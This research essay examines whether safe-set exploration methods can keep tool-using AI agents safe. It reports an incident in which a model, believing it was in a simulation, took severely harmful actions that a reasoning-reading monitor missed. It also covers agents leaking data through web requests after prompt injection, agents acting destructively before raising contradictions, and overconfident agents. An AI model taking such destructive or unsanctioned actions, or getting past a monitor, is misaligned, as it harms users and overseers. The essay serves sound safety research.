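A sealed simulation is an ideal initial safe set, since nothing an agent does there can hurt anyone outside. The belief "this is a simulation" therefore certifies every action as safe, and if it is false, none of those certificates is valid. This suggests that the certificate shouldn't depend on the agent's own reasoning. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor also accepted the reasoning. The company believes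 that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents.

When Anthropic recreated part of that incident in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

### A seed set of harmless commands

The proofs for safe sets don't cover an agent with files, email and a shell, so applying any part of them to such an agent is an inference. The experiments relevant to each part had other purposes.

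The obvious seed set would be commands that only read, such as listing a folder or opening a document. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a way to identify them. The paper rates 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Its five classes are no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. It rates 333 tools (62%) as having no effect and 115 as irreversible.

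These are draft ratings that the researchers made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. Labels from the tools' developers can also mislead. Of 292 tools that developers had labeled read-only, Waghmare and Sufi rated ten as irreversible. A seed set has to be right before the agent starts, so even a few such errors matter.

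A read-only command can still do harm. An agent that requests a web page also sends out the page's address, which can contain private information from a file the agent read earlier. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which agents had followed an attacker's instructions, and linked 29 of the attacks to a particular action. A rule requiring permission before any write would have stopped 18 of these actions. A rule that also treats web requests as possible leaks once the agent has read data would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have led to 1,904 permission requests, compared with 1,895 under the first.

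Whether a web request is safe depends on what the agent has already read, so the agent's seed set would have to specify histories as well as commands.

### A measure of harm

SafeOpt gets a safety measurement after every trial. When an agent edits files, a program could count the changes it makes outside a permitted folder, though this wouldn't show whether the changes inside the folder were wanted. Safety is harder to measure for email, because the agent can confirm that it sent a message but usually can't observe who forwarded it or what the recipients did with it.

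A limit on task success may not prevent harm, as with the drone that crashed while its tracking score was improving. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility instead. Before an agent makes a change, the program searches a set of handwritten rules for steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest score counts for the whole sequence. The program blocks any change that scores below 0.8. For example, it blocks a booking if the rules count the cancellation fee as a 30% loss, because the score is then at most 0.7.

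Kang and colleagues tested blocking with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a larger one fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The researchers note that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, so the results show how blocking affects task performance but not how much it improves safety.

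The score also differs from a sensor reading because it records what the people who wrote the rules believed, and running the tool doesn't correct it. Unlike a safe set, the set of permitted actions grows only when a person writes another rule.

### Commands that look alike

To judge how similar two text commands are, a designer might be tempted to count the characters that differ. Consider two shell commands:

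`rm -r build*`

`rm -r build *`

The first command deletes everything in the current folder whose name starts with "build", which programmers often do to clear out old files. The second has one extra space, so it deletes the item called "build" and then every other visible item in the folder.

Let safety be the share of the user's other files that survive, with a threshold of 0.99. The first command scores 1 and the second scores 0, although they are one character apart. The Lipschitz constant L must therefore be at least 1 per character. By SafeOpt's rule, a perfect reading for the first command guarantees only

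1 − 1 × 1 = 0

for any command one character away, so it certifies none of them. With a smaller L, the agent could certify the second command and delete the user's work. Closeness of text certifies nothing.

Even identical commands can have different effects. The second command, for example, does no damage in a folder that contains only old build files. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with closing a browser tab. When they restored the tab, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. If options at distance zero can differ in safety, no value of L is large enough.

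A better description would compare the effects of commands, such as which files change and who receives which information. But to compare two commands before running them, an agent must be able to predict their effects, which is the hard part. It could first run the commands on a copy of the files, if an accurate copy is available.

Current models often miss small differences that should change what they do. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools, and the agent should act in one but refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter of them right.

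Each pair of tasks had one version where the agent should act and one where it shouldn't. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 81% of the first kind and 59% of the second. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason.

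### Confidence that can be trusted

Safe-set exploration requires an agent's uncertainty estimates to be reliable enough to set a worst case. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of dangerous commands, so the model can estimate a risk before its first attempt, unlike the curious agents that learned about lava by dying. However, the estimate is useful for certification only if it is accurate.

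Agents' measured confidence in their own success is often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that some agents that succeed on 22% of tasks predict a 77% success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the method.

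Correcting an agent's average estimate wouldn't be enough to identify safe commands. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time and always gives its chances as 22% is right on average, but it gives the same estimate for a safe command as for a dangerous one.

These studies also measure an agent's confidence that it will succeed, which is different from its confidence that an action is safe. For example, an agent can be correctly certain that it will be able to delete a folder but wrong about whether anyone still needs it.

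The standard for a safe set is stricter still, because its bounds have to hold for a whole run of commands. An agent could ask a person whenever a situation is unfamiliar instead of relying on its own estimates, but it would still need to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Software can return to an earlier state more easily than robots can, because a computer can save a copy of its state. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes isolated branches in which an agent tries several approaches and keeps the results of one. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment but preserves a memory of earlier attempts.

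*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that saves files and running programs between an agent's actions and can return to any saved point. In tests on system administration and databases, it made tasks take 1–3% longer. In a version of Mario, an agent that could go back to earlier points after dying scored 15 times as much as one without Planarian. Some of that gain came from changes in the game's timing, since an agent also beat the one without Planarian when the system saved its game but didn't let it go back. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, scores were 1.4 times as high with Planarian.

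An agent that goes back after a fatal move is allowed to fail and then recover, which is the opposite of how a safe set works. This is similar to how the curious game-players could restart without penalty, and it is reasonable as long as the failure stays inside the copy.

Changes to remote services are harder to undo because the agent's computer can't save the services' state. For databases, Planarian records the old values before each change so it can restore them. It rejects any remote request it can't reverse, much like SafeMDP's returnability test. The guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the same data.

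Waghmare and Sufi tested eight cases in which another person edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file each time, but erased the other person's work. A more careful method, which merges the versions, removed the agent's change and kept the person's in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both had edited the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. SafeMDP's rover can rely on its map staying the same while it explores, but other people can change the files in a shared folder, so going back to the starting state can itself do harm.

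The tests also covered a standard way of undoing a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It normally restored everything the researchers measured, but if the agent was partway through merging two versions, it lost the record of that merge. A tool's undo command is therefore weak evidence that a change can be reversed until someone has tested it in the situation where the agent will need it.

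Some actions can't be undone. Deleting the sender's copy of an email doesn't make the recipient forget it. Under a strict returnability rule, an agent could never email an outsider, however harmless the message. A useful email agent would need an exception for such messages, and a person would have to approve each one or define in advance which ones are acceptable.
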